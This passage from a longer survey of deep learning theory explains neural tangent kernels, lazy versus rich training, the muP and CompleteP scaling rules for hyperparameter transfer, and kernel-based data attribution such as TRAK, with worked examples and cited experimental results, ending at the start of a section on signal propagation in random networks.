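The dispute over the information bottleneck lasted partly because researchers could not agree on how to measure its central quantity. The neural tangent kernel framework, borrowed from the theory of kernel methods, avoids this problem because its central quantity is an inner product of gradients, which researchers can compute for a network at any point in training. The framework also has a theorem about when training a network amounts to kernel regression, an older and much better understood method.

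### Kernel regression

A *kernel* K(x, x′) is a function that scores the similarity of two inputs. Kernel regression predicts the label of a new input x from its similarities to the n training inputs:

f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + … + aₙK(x, xₙ).

The method chooses the coefficients aᵢ so that f reproduces the training labels, which means solving n linear equations in n unknowns. In matrix form the answer is

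f(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y,

where K is the table of similarities between training inputs, k(x) lists the similarities of the new input to each of them, and y lists the labels.

For example, suppose two training inputs each have similarity 1 to themselves and 0.5 to each other, and their labels are +1 and −1. The coefficients are then 2 and −2. For a new input with similarity 0.8 to the first and 0.4 to the second, the prediction is 2 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.8.

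The user picks the kernel before training, so the labels affect only the coefficients. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, in which similarity decreases as the inputs get farther apart. Many users also add a *ridge* penalty, which makes the function smoother but lets its predictions miss the training labels slightly.

### From gradient descent to a kernel

Consider a network with a single output f(x; θ). While the weights stay close to their starting values θ₀, a first-order expansion describes the output well:

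f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀),

where ∇f lists the rates at which the output changes with each weight. This *linearised* network is linear in the weights but still a nonlinear function of the input.

Now train the network on the squared loss, L = ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², with steps so small that the weights move continuously:

dθ/dt = −Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ).

The output on any input x changes at the rate ∇f(x) · dθ/dt, so

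df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), with K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

This K is the *neural tangent kernel*. It measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on another.

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* that the equation for the outputs is exact at any width. But the gradients depend on the weights, so K normally changes during training. If K stays constant, the equation has a simple solution. Let r be the list of errors on the training examples, so that dr/dt = −Kr. An *eigenvector* of K is a pattern of errors that K only multiplies by a number, its *eigenvalue* λ. The error along each of these patterns, or *modes*, shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt).

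Suppose two training inputs are very similar, with K equal to 5.05 for each input with itself and 4.95 between them. The eigenvalues of K are 10, for the error the two examples share, and 0.1, for the difference between their errors. The labels are 1 and 0, and both outputs start at 0.

| Time | Shared error left | Difference left | Output, label 1 | Output, label 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37% | 99% | 0.32 | 0.31 |
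| 0.46 | 1% | 96% | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0% | 37% | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 46 | 0% | 1% | 0.995 | 0.005 |

The network quickly learns the average label of the two inputs, but takes 100 times as long to learn the difference between their labels. If all the eigenvalues are positive, the training error eventually goes to zero, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. If the outputs also start at zero, the final function is exactly the kernel regression solution.

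### The theorem and its conditions

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that K becomes constant in the *infinite-width limit*, where the number of neurons in each hidden layer grows without bound. The proof covers fully connected networks with independent Gaussian starting weights, in which the weighted sum entering each neuron is multiplied by 1/√m, where m is the width of the previous layer. The proof takes the hidden layers to infinite width one after another.

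The theorem has two parts. The first is that K converges at the start of training to a fixed kernel that depends only on the depth, the nonlinear function and the variance of the starting weights. This requires the nonlinear function to have a bounded slope. The second is that K keeps this value throughout any fixed training time. This also requires the nonlinear function to have a bounded second derivative and the total error signal during training to stay bounded, as it does for the squared loss.

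A wide network has so many weights that training can change the output as much as required while moving each weight only slightly. These movements are so small that the gradients hardly change.

These conditions exclude ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero, and require layers to widen one at a time, which doesn't happen in any real network. Arora and colleagues proved a version for ReLU networks with equal, finite widths and unlimited training time. Their proof requires a small initial output and a width larger than some polynomial in the number of training examples and several other quantities. That width may be far larger than that of any network in use. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) proved in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that the gap between a network and its linearised version shrinks at least as fast as 1/√m as the width m grows. Their proof requires a learning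 rate below 2/(λₘᵢₙ + λₘₐₓ), where λₘᵢₙ and λₘₐₓ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the limiting kernel. If these are 0.1 and 10, the learning rate must be below about 0.2.

### Predictions that held

The theory predicts the whole course of training, which makes it easy to test. Jacot and colleagues took 512 handwritten digits and set a target that differed from the network's starting output along a single mode. In theory, the network's function should move straight towards the target, and the error should decay at a rate given by that mode's eigenvalue. They trained networks with widths of 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and the wider ones followed the prediction more closely. The narrower ones learned faster than predicted, probably because their kernels grew during training.

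In tests on larger networks, Lee and colleagues compared a wide residual network, a type used for real image tasks, with its linearised version on the full CIFAR-10 training set. Their outputs, loss and accuracy stayed close throughout training. Lee and colleagues also trained 100 fully connected networks of width 8,192 from different random starts, and the theory correctly predicted the average output and its spread. The agreement worsened with more training data and improved with width.

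A second group of predictions concerns generalisation, and uses the modes of the kernel over the whole distribution of inputs, not just the training set. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, used a method from statistical physics to derive a formula for the average test error. The formula depends on the eigenvalues, the share of the correct function in each mode, and the noise in the labels. Kernel regression learns modes with large eigenvalues from fewer examples, so it generalises well when most of the correct function lies in those modes.

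Canatar and colleagues tested this on two tasks, distinguishing the digit 0 from 1 and 8 from 9. The tangent kernel of a two-layer network had almost the same eigenvalues for both tasks, but the labels for 0 and 1 were more concentrated in the modes with the largest eigenvalues. The formula predicted that test error would fall faster for 0 and 1, and the measured curves closely matched this prediction. The formula was similarly accurate for a Gaussian kernel on MNIST and CIFAR-10. With noisy labels, test error could rise as training examples were added, an effect related to double descent.

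These experiments used kernel machines, so the results carry over to a network only to the extent that its kernel stays constant. The formula also requires knowing the correct function, including its values on inputs outside the training set. It therefore explains why one task is easier than another but cannot replace a test set.

Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, reached equivalent formulas with basic linear algebra, together with the usual assumption that the kernel's features behave like Gaussian random variables. This makes their derivation a simple rival to the one from physics. They define the *learnability* of a mode as the overlap between the mode and what the kernel learns when that mode is the target. It runs from 0 for no learning to 1 for perfect learning, and its estimated value is

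λᵢ / (λᵢ + κ),

where, without a ridge penalty, κ is the number that makes the learnabilities add up to n. For a kernel with just two modes, with eigenvalues 10 and 0.1, and a single training example, κ is 1. The first mode gets a learnability of 0.91 and the second gets 0.09.

The individual learnability values are estimates, but with n examples they sum to exactly n for any kernel, so no kernel can learn everything well. In a small experiment with ten points on a circle, the total was exactly n for kernel regression and approximately n for wide networks.

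This helps explain the random-label puzzle, at least for kernel machines. A kernel machine can fit any labels, but random labels are spread over all the modes, including the many with almost no learnability. It generalises well from true labels if they are concentrated in the top modes.

### Trained networks do better than their kernels

Arora and colleagues found an efficient way to calculate the exact limiting kernel for convolutional networks and compared it with finite networks on CIFAR-10. Neither method used tricks such as data augmentation. Half of the designs included *global average pooling*, which averages each feature over the whole image. The table gives test accuracy.

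| Layers | Plain network | Its kernel | Network with pooling | Its kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.97% | 64.47% | 63.81% | 70.47% |
| 4 | 60.20% | 65.52% | 80.93% | 75.93% |
| 6 | 64.11% | 66.03% | 83.75% | 76.73% |
| 11 | 69.48% | 65.90% | 82.92% | 77.43% |
| 21 | 75.57% | 64.09% | 83.30% | 77.08% |

The best kernel reached 77.43% accuracy, ten points above the previous record for a fixed kernel, but the corresponding network reached 82.92%. Kernels beat their networks for four of the shallower designs, although the three-layer plain network never fully fitted its training data. Going from 3 to 21 layers raised the plain network's accuracy by almost 16 points but barely changed its kernel's, so the infinite-width limit does not capture most of the benefit of depth in these networks.

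In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) tested whether a small correction could fix a gap of five or six points. They measured how quickly test error falls as the number of training examples, n, grows. If test error is proportional to n^(−β), a larger β means that it falls faster. They trained a convolutional network to tell dogs from horses and compared it with its kernel at the start of training and with the infinite-width kernel.

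| Learner | Exponent β | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | about 10 times as much |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | about 26 times as much |
| Network's own starting kernel | 0.185 | about 42 times as much |

If these power laws continue to hold, the gap will keep growing as the amount of data increases. The network kept its advantage when Vyas and colleagues made it narrower or wider, used a learning rate three times higher or ten times lower, or removed the randomness from gradient descent.

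The theorem implies that the network's advantage over the kernel must disappear at a large enough width, and Vyas and colleagues saw signs of this. On 1,000 images of house numbers, the network's test error first fell as they widened it, then rose towards the error of the infinite-width kernel.

The assumption that the kernel stays constant fails at ordinary widths. In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) followed the kernel of a standard residual network over 200 *epochs*, or passes through the training data. To measure how good the kernel was at each stage, they trained the network normally up to that point, linearised it, and trained only the linearised version from then on. After three or four epochs, the kernel gave an error at most a third of the starting kernel's. After 30 to 90 epochs, it matched the fully trained network.

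Even at a very low learning rate, the full network outperformed its linearised version if the linearisation took place in the first few epochs. A high learning rate was therefore not the only reason for the gap between them.

Fort and colleagues reported that the kernel changes rapidly for the first two or three epochs and more slowly after that. Vyas and colleagues dispute the slowdown. When they plotted error against time, both on logarithmic scales, the kernel hardly improved for about half an epoch and then improved at a steady rate for most of training. They note that the two sets of measurements are compatible, so the disagreement is mainly about which scale to use. Both groups found that the kernel changes during training and that this change improves the results.

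### Lazy and rich training

*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) showed that the scale of a network's output, rather than its width, makes it behave like a kernel machine. Great width can lead to this behaviour by changing the scale. The paper calls training *lazy* when the network stays close to its linearised version throughout, so that its internal features barely change. In *rich* training, the features change substantially.

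A model with a single weight shows the effect. Its output is α(w² − 1), where w starts at 1, and the target output is 1. Training ends when w² = 1 + 1/α. The tangent kernel is the square of the output's slope with respect to w, (2αw)², so it grows by a factor of 1 + 1/α during training. The kernel doubles when α = 1 but grows by only 1% when α = 100, because the weight then has to change very little to reach the target. The same argument works for almost any model whose output starts near zero, whatever its width.

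Chizat and colleagues tested lazy training on VGG-11, a convolutional network, with CIFAR-10. They subtracted the network's initial output so that training began with an output of zero, multiplied the result by α, and raised α from 1 to 10 million. Test accuracy fell substantially and then levelled off as the network became lazy. In a second experiment with much wider networks, the lazy VGG-11 reached 61.7% test accuracy, compared with 89.7% for the ordinary one, and a lazy residual network reached 56.7%, compared with 91.0%.

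These gaps of 28 and 34 points overstate how much accuracy a fixed kernel loses. The lazy networks reached only 61.0% and 55.0% accuracy on their training data, because many of the kernel's eigenvalues were so small that gradient descent made little progress along the corresponding modes. Arora and colleagues solved the equations directly and got 77.43% from a different design. Laziness therefore both slowed the optimisation and prevented these networks from learning features.

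Lazy training prevents feature learning because the kernel depends only on the architecture and the starting weights, and cannot adapt to the labels. Suppose the inputs are random points on a sphere in 100 dimensions and the label is the product of the first two coordinates, scaled to have an average square of 1. Because the limiting kernel of a fully connected network treats all directions alike, all 5,049 independent quadratic patterns of this kind have the same learnability. With 1,000 examples, the conservation law in *The Eigenlearning Framework* limits each to at most 1,000/5,049, or about 0.2. By another result in the same paper, the average squared test error is then at least 0.64, compared with 1 for always answering zero.

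A network in rich training can do better by turning its first-layer weights towards the two coordinates that matter. The 2026 overview by Simon and colleagues lists several proofs that nonlinear networks need fewer examples than kernel methods when the correct function has this kind of hidden structure.

The choice of scale also determines what happens as a network gets wider. For a two-layer network with m hidden neurons, Chizat and colleagues found that dividing the output by √m led to lazy training and poor generalisation at large widths. When they divided by m instead, the neurons' weights still changed substantially and the test error stayed low. Later theorists used similar scalings to construct infinite-width limits in which networks learn features.

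The tangent kernel is therefore an exact theory of one limit. Within that limit, it explains why training succeeds and which functions the network will generalise on. It does not explain how networks learn representations, because features do not change in the limit. Lee and colleagues had suggested that "a surprising number of realistic neural networks" might be close to the limit. The later measurements count against this suggestion but not against the theorem, which applies only under its stated conditions.

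Those conditions are also easy to check by calculating K before and after training. If K has changed a lot, the constant-kernel theory does not describe that network. Humphreys asked for this kind of check on a borrowed template, and information bottleneck theory had no comparable test. The test also gave theorists the more precise problem of explaining how the kernel changes and why the change helps.

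### Fine-tuning and data attribution

The linear approximation is more useful when the features are already good. In *fine-tuning*, engineers train a model that has already learned from a large body of data a little more on a specific task. The expansion starts from the pretrained weights instead of random ones, so the kernel reflects what the model has learned.

In 2023, Malladi and colleagues extended the theory to the fine-tuning of language models. According to *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026), they found that kernel behaviour depends critically on a meaningful prompt, which presents the task in a form that suits the pretrained model. They also bounded the difference between the kernel of full fine-tuning and that of *low-rank adaptation*, a popular method that trains a small number of added weights. The 2026 paper uses properties of the kernel to predict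 how well different fine-tuning choices will perform. It also notes that several earlier studies relied on linearised fine-tuning without measuring how closely real fine-tuning matched it.

Such measurements matter because the original theorem assumes random starting weights. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) describes a 2025 extension of the theorem to pretrained weights, but it covers only fully connected networks. Language models are instead built around a mechanism called attention. For a simplified form of attention, *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* (2026) argues that realistic widths are too small for the kernel theory to apply. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026), which uses the theory to reduce the memory that fine-tuning needs, therefore directly checks for laziness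 in LLaMA-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights.

Linearity also helps engineers combine models. If outputs are linear in the weights, adding the weight changes from two fine-tuning runs adds their effects on the outputs. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) reports that tangent-kernel approximations make these combinations more predictable and keep the tasks from interfering with each other.

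Another use is *data attribution*, which asks how a model's prediction would change if a particular training example were missing. The direct method is to remove the example and retrain, which is far too expensive to repeat for every example. For a linear model, a formula gives a good estimate without retraining. TRAK, a method that Park and colleagues published in 2023, applies this idea to neural networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lays out its steps:

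1. Linearise the network around its trained weights.
2. Compress the gradient for each example with a random projection, since the full gradient has as many entries as the network has weights.
3. Estimate the influence of each training example in the compressed linear model.
4. Average the estimates over a few separately trained networks.

TRAK's results are about as good as those of an earlier method that retrains many models on random subsets of the data, and it uses much less compute. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) writes TRAK for language models as a kernel calculation, using a table of inner products between the gradients of training documents. *Concept-TRAK* (2025) adapts the approach to image generators. TRAK uses the trained network's kernel, so the kernel does not need to have stayed constant since the start of training.

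The linear approximation still introduces errors. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses the method mathematically and finds that its approximations can make the estimated influences very inaccurate, but proves that TRAK can separate examples with a large influence from those with a small one. TRAK is therefore a reasonable way to find the training examples that most influenced a prediction, but not to measure how much influence each one had.

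## Did infinite-width theory give engineers something they can use?

The tangent kernel describes an infinite-width limit in which features do not change during training. In a second infinite-width limit, features keep changing, and research on it produced training rules that developers of large language models have adopted. Researchers still disagree about why the rules work and how much of their success is due to the theory.

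### A limit in which features keep changing

Physicists use *mean-field theory* for systems with too many interacting parts to follow individually. They treat each part as if it responds to the average effect of all the others. Around 2018, several groups applied the idea to networks with one hidden layer. They made the output an average over the neurons, so they only had to track how the neurons were distributed.

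Mean-field scaling averages the neurons' contributions, dividing their sum by the number of neurons, n, while kernel scaling divides it by √n. This change of scale kept training rich for Chizat and colleagues, and it needs a learning rate n times higher to compensate. Suppose n is 10,000 and every quantity unrelated to width is about 1. With kernel scaling, one training step changes each neuron's activity by about 1/√n, or 0.01. These changes all push the output in the same direction, so together they change it by about 1. With mean-field scaling, each neuron's activity changes by about 1, and so does the output. The mean-field output starts close to zero, at about 0.01.

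It was unclear how to extend this to deeper networks. Some earlier attempts gave the weights between hidden layers such small starting values that training could not move the network from its starting point. In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) studied a family of scaling rules. Each rule uses powers of the width to set a fixed multiplier on each layer's weights, the spread of their random starting values, and the learning rate. A rule is *stable* if activities and outputs do not grow without bound as the network widens, and *nontrivial* if training still changes the network's function. Yang and Hu proved that every stable, nontrivial rule leads to either a kernel limit or a limit with feature learning, but not both. The theorem covers fully connected networks with tanh or a smoothed ReLU, trained for a number of steps that does not grow with width.

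The default settings of common software lead to the kernel limit. As the network's width n grows, these settings require the learning rate to shrink in proportion to 1/n to keep the outputs from diverging, and the features then stop changing. Yang and Hu proposed the *maximal update parameterisation*, or muP, which lets every layer change as much as it can without diverging. On CIFAR-10, the highest usable learning rate fell in proportion to 1/n with the default settings and stayed constant with muP, as the theory predicted.

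They also calculated the feature-learning limit exactly for Word2Vec, an early method for representing words as lists of numbers, and tested it on analogies, such as finding the word that is to "queen" as "man" is to "woman". The feature-learning limit outperformed both the kernel limit and finite networks, and the finite networks approached it as they got wider.

### The rules, layer by layer

The exponents in muP come from how sums grow with the number of terms. A neuron that receives input from a layer of width n adds up n terms. The starting weights are random, so these terms mostly cancel, and their sum is about √n times the size of a typical term. Training builds its updates out of the inputs themselves, so the terms from an update tend to be correlated and add up to about n times the size of a typical term.

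Under muP, the total input to each neuron should stay about the same size at every width, and each training step should change it by about the same amount. This fixes the size of the weights in each layer:

- **Hidden weights** connect two wide layers. Their random starting values should be about 1/√n, and their updates about 1/n.
- **Output weights** should start at about 1/n and have updates of about 1/n. The starting values are smaller than for hidden weights because training soon makes the last hidden layer's activity correlated with the output weights.
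- **Input weights** receive a fixed number of inputs, such as pixels, however wide the network is. Neither their starting values nor their updates need to change with width.

The learning rate that produces these updates depends on the training method. Most language models use Adam, a variant of gradient descent that rescales each weight's gradient so that the step is about as large as the learning rate. The learning rate should therefore scale as the desired update does. In stochastic gradient descent, the step is proportional to the gradient, which shrinks as 1/n for input and hidden weights, so these weights need a learning rate n times higher than with Adam.

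| Weights | Starting spread | Learning rate, Adam | Learning rate, stochastic gradient descent | Adam, from width 256 to 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | constant | constant | n | no change |
| Hidden | 1/√n | 1/n | constant | spread ÷ 4, rate ÷ 16 |
| Output | 1/n | 1/n | 1/n | spread ÷ 16, rate ÷ 16 |

muP also has to change attention, which compares words by taking the inner product of two lists of d numbers. The usual formula divides the result by √d, which is right if the lists are unrelated. Training makes them correlated, so muP divides by d instead.

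Under muP, an engineer could tune the learning rate and other *hyperparameters*, the settings chosen before training, on a small *proxy* model and copy them to a large one. Suppose the best learning rate for a network of width 256 is 0.004, and the engineer makes the network 16 times wider, at 4,096. The input weights keep the rate of 0.004, and the hidden and output weights get 0.004/16, or 0.00025. The engineer should not need to tune the base rate of 0.004 again, because the theory predicts that the curve of final loss against the base rate settles into a fixed shape as the network widens, so its lowest point settles too.

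### Tests on language models

In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Yang, Hu and colleagues first tested the prediction on small networks. With the default settings, the best learning rate on CIFAR-10 shifted by roughly a factor of ten between widths of 256 and 8,192. With muP, the best rate at width 128 was also the best at 8,192. They then tried copying settings from smaller proxy models to larger models.

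| Large model | Proxy | Result with copied settings | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation model, 40 million weights | 4 million | 35.33 (median translation score, higher is better) | 35.00, tuning the large model directly |
| BERT-large, 350 million | 13 million | 1.683 (test loss) | 1.731, an established set of hyperparameters |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 40 million | 1.98 (validation loss) | 2.03, original hyperparameters |

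The translation experiment had the best controls. Both methods used the same amount of computing, enough for 64 trials on the proxy or 5 on the large model, and the researchers repeated each search 25 times. When they copied settings from the proxy without muP, training diverged.

The GPT-3 experiment is the most striking, because tuning took only 7% as much compute as training the large model. The proxy had a width of 256 and the large model a width of 4,096. The tuned model performed about as well as a published GPT-3 model with twice as many weights. But some of the improvement could have come from other differences between the tuned model and the researchers' rerun of the original. They discovered afterwards that the rerun used a different form of attention, and they had trained the tuned model with higher numerical precision to stop it from diverging.

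Engineers can also use the method in reverse to diagnose failures. When a model of width 8,192 diverged during training, the researchers transferred its settings to a model of width 256, which also diverged. They found that the small model's attention scores were blowing up, and later confirmed the same cause in the large one.

Developers have adopted muP, which makes it a usable method whatever the status of its derivation. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists several language models whose published recipes used variants of muP, including Cerebras-GPT, MiniCPM and Falcon-H1. It adds that configuration files for xAI's Grok-2 suggest that model used muP, and that Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4.

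### Extending the rules to depth

The original theory covers only width, but *Tensor Programs V* found in experiments that many settings also transferred between networks of different depths. Some, such as the best spread of starting weights, did not transfer well.

Language models use the *transformer* design, in which each block of layers adds its output to a running total. In a deep network the total can grow too large, so theorists multiply each block's output by L^(−α), where L is the depth. They disagreed about α. One group argued in 2023 that no value of α would let settings transfer across depth, and that 1/2 worked best in practice. Another found that α = 1 allowed better learning in very deep networks.

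In *Don't be lazy* (2025), Dey, Zhang and colleagues compared α = 1/2 with α = 1 in transformers with 2 to 128 layers. Going from 2 layers to 128 divides each block's output by 8 if α is 1/2, and by 64 if α is 1. Contrary to the 2023 argument, only α = 1 kept the best learning rate and initial weight spread stable. Dey and colleagues explain that the layers become lazy as depth grows if α is 1/2, but not if it is 1.

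The resulting rules, called CompleteP, were selected using the theoretical criterion that no layer should become lazy, and they also saved computing. For models with 1.9 billion weights, CompleteP needed 11.8% less computing than muP to reach the same loss when each method used its best shape, and 34.4% less for a model with 179 layers.

### How quickly does the best learning rate settle?

The theorem describes what happens as width goes to infinity, but engineers need to know whether a width of 256 is enough. Simon and colleagues, who are generally optimistic about deep learning theory, concede that the asymptotic theory does not fully explain the method's success. Real models have widths far smaller than their number of training examples, and transfer is useful only if the best settings stabilise quickly as width grows.

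Tuning the learning rate on a small proxy is useful only if the best learning rate converges much faster than the loss as width increases. The proxy has to be wide enough that its best learning rate would barely change with more width. But if its loss would barely change either, there would be no reason to train the larger model. The infinite-width argument doesn't imply this difference in speed, which *Tensor Programs V* calls a theoretical puzzle.

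Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, showed that tuning a proxy beats tuning the large model directly, for the same large computing budget, only if the squared error in the learning rate shrinks faster with width than the remaining gap in loss. The error is squared because, near the bottom of the loss curve, a slightly wrong learning rate raises the loss in proportion to the square of the error. For example, if making a network 16 times wider divides its loss gap by 16, the error in the learning rate has to fall by a factor of more than 4.

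Using muP does not guarantee that a learning rate tuned on a narrow network will suit a wider one. Ghosh and colleagues trained a two-layer network on an artificial task in which only a few directions in the input mattered. Even with muP, the best learning rate jumped at a width of 8,192, so an engineer who had tuned a narrower network would have chosen a poor rate for this one. Ghosh and colleagues also describe a 2025 proof by Hayou that the best learning rate of a linear network under muP approaches a nonzero limit as width grows. The proof supports the original prediction but does not by itself make transfer worthwhile, because the rate could approach its limit too slowly.

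To explain why transfer usually works, Ghosh and colleagues divided the fall in loss during training into two parts. One came from the few directions in each weight matrix that reduced the loss most, and the other came from all the remaining directions. In transformers, the first part accounted for most of the improvement and was almost the same at every width, while the second part grew with width. If the first part mostly determines the best learning rate, engineers can find that rate using a small model, even though its loss is higher than a large model's.

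This explains transfer after the fact, but the explanation can be tested further. The same analysis of Muon, a newer training method, showed improvement spread over many more directions. The explanation therefore suggests that the best learning rate could be less stable across widths for Muon than for Adam, which an experiment can check.

### Is weight decay doing the work?

A more serious challenge concerns *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. *Tensor Programs V* classified it as regularisation and left it outside the theory. Kosson and colleagues argue that in practice it mainly controls how large the updates are relative to the weights, and that this is why the learning rate transfers for most of training, after the first part.

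In standard implementations, weight decay multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. Gradient updates make the weights grow and decay shrinks them, until the two effects balance. From then on, the size of an update relative to the weights is proportional to √(ηλ).

When a network becomes 16 times wider, muP divides η by 16. If λ stays the same, relative updates eventually become 4 times smaller, as muP's derivation prescribes. With *independent* weight decay, the engineer multiplies λ by 16, so ηλ stays constant and relative updates eventually have the same size at every width. This contradicts the derivation, but several groups had found that it gave better transfer. Kosson and colleagues confirmed the finding on language models with up to a billion weights and 20 billion *tokens* (pieces of text) of training data. With no weight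 decay, transfer quality was in between.

They traced the contradiction to muP's assumption that updates line up with a layer's inputs better than the weights do, by a factor that grows as the square root of the width. Their measurements showed this at the start of training, but the factor soon fell to about 1 at every width they compared.

Large batches help explain the fall. An update from one token lines up perfectly with that token's input, but each batch contained 1,048,576 tokens, while the layers had at most 6,144 inputs. In a simplified calculation with unrelated tokens, the combined interference from the rest of the batch is √(1,048,576/6,144), or about 13, times as strong as a token's own contribution. The infinite-width derivation assumes instead that the width is much larger than the batch.

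On this account, muP helps mainly by acting as a *warm-up*, a period of smaller steps at the start of training. When Kosson and colleagues removed muP's scaling and added a warm-up that rose exponentially, the learning rate again transferred well, although the schedule could need tuning and training was slightly less stable at high learning rates. Lengthening the usual linear warm-up did not work as well. Image networks did not need the extra warm-up.

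These experiments undermine the original explanation more than the method. The successful warm-up still started with a learning rate divided by the ratio of the widths, as muP prescribes. The theory correctly describes the start of training, and a different mechanism keeps the updates in proportion afterwards. Engineers can use both, and CompleteP's rules already include multiplying weight decay by the width ratio.

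### Could engineers have found the rules without the theory?

The AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan, who doubts that a full theory of deep learning will emerge, initially gave infinite-width theory little credit for muP. Chan argued that engineers could have found the scaling rules by experiment or derived them from a toy model of a linear network. These methods would be simple rivals to infinite-width theory, in the sense used for Hopfield's storage estimate.

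The theorists themselves have derived muP with elementary linear algebra, in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023). They start with a deep linear network and one training step on one example, and measure each weight matrix by its *spectral norm*, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. A list of n numbers of size about 1 has a length of about √n, so a layer that turns p such numbers into q should stretch its input by about √(q/p). Its update should have a spectral norm of the same order. They recover muP from this condition, then extend the argument to nonlinear networks, several examples and more steps.

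The experimental route also has some support. Dey and colleagues cite researchers who made settings transfer across width by normalising layers, with results consistent with muP. Kosson and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Everett and others in which the default settings worked as well as or better than full muP once each layer had a suitable learning rate, so some of muP's other changes may be unnecessary.

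The theorists' best answer is that a toy model can suggest a rule but cannot show that the alternatives fail. Yang and Hu's classification covers nonlinear networks over many training steps, and shows that the other stable rules either stop features from changing or leave some layers without their full updates. The history also supports the theorists. *Tensor Programs V* points out that practitioners had long guessed the settings of large models from small ones, with inconsistent results.

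Chan partly retracted the criticism in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a 2026 forum post. Chan had thought of muP as the work of one brilliant individual, but now traced it to two lines of mean-field research, one on feature learning in two-layer networks and the other, from Google Brain, on how signals pass through deep networks with random weights. Chan concluded that this tradition had made cumulative progress and falsifiable predictions that held up in practice.

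The theory therefore deserves credit for the discovery. But the success of transfer is weak evidence for the infinite-width description, because the linear-algebra argument gives the same rules without any infinite-width calculation.

### The discretization hypothesis

Theorists who study infinite networks usually assume that real ones resemble them. Simon and colleagues call this the *discretization hypothesis*, which holds that most practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite models. They compare a finite network to a calculation of heat flow on a grid of points, where a finer grid gives a more accurate answer. If the hypothesis is right, making a network smaller saves computing and data but generally worsens its performance.

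Experiments with muP are consistent with this. *Tensor Programs V* trained four-layer transformers with the same settings at widths from 256 to 32,768, and the wider models matched or beat the narrower ones at almost every point in training. The researchers had the resources for only one run at each width.

To falsify the hypothesis, someone would have to show that finite size brings a general benefit that nothing else can provide. The advantage of ordinary networks over their tangent kernels is a benefit of finite width, but it does not qualify because an infinite network can also learn features under a different scaling. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since a theorist can propose another limit when one fails. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet made the hypothesis precise.

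A precise version would have to specify what else grows with the width. For example, muP's limit holds the batch size fixed, but the batches in Kosson and colleagues' experiments were much larger than the width. Theorists can instead let several quantities, such as the amount of data and the number of weights, grow together at a fixed ratio. Simon and colleagues think limits of this kind are probably necessary to explain hyperparameter transfer.

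## Which predictions from statistical physics were confirmed?

Statistical physics is the study of how large numbers of interacting parts behave collectively. Physicists in this field routinely work with limits in which the amount of data and the number of weights grow together. They describe a magnet, for example, by a few averages over its atoms. An *order parameter* is an average whose value distinguishes one phase of a system from another. In the Ising model of a magnet, it is the magnetisation, the mean of all the spins. Nearly every sample of a large system has almost the same magnetisation, so calculating the typical value also predicts the value for an individual magnet.

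Classical learning theory seeks guarantees that hold for every source of data. If a class of functions has VC dimension d and a learner fits m examples perfectly, the standard bound on its true error is roughly d/m. *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, by Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, explains that this bound can't be improved much without assuming something about the data. It also notes that networks with more weights than training examples had sometimes learned handwritten characters well, although the bound guarantees nothing in that case. Physicists had calculated typical learning curves for particular tasks, and some of these had sudden drops in error that no d/m curve has. The drawback of their approach is that the theorist must specify where the inputs come from.

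Simon and colleagues say this older tradition has produced satisfying theories of average behaviour, but only for simple models. Its record is best judged on specific calculations, starting with one about untrained deep networks.

### How a signal passes through random layers

Take a fully connected network with N neurons in every layer. Each starting weight is random, with mean zero and variance σ_w²/N, and each neuron also has a random constant, its *bias*, with variance σ_b². The total input to neuron i in the next layer is

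zᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ φ(zⱼ) + bᵢ,

where φ is the nonlinear function and the zⱼ are the total inputs in the current layer. The N terms in the sum are independent, so their variances add, and each contributes σ_w²/N times φ(zⱼ)². A sum of many independent terms is also approximately Gaussian. If q is the variance of the total inputs in layer l, the variance in the next layer is therefore

qₗ₊₁ = σ_w² E[φ(√qₗ ζ)²] + σ_b²,

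where ζ is a standard Gaussian variable and E is its average. The individual weights have dropped out, and a single order parameter follows a simple rule from layer to layer. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, compared this rule with simulations of single tanh networks with 1,000 neurons per layer. The two agreed well, and q often settled to a fixed value q* within four layers.

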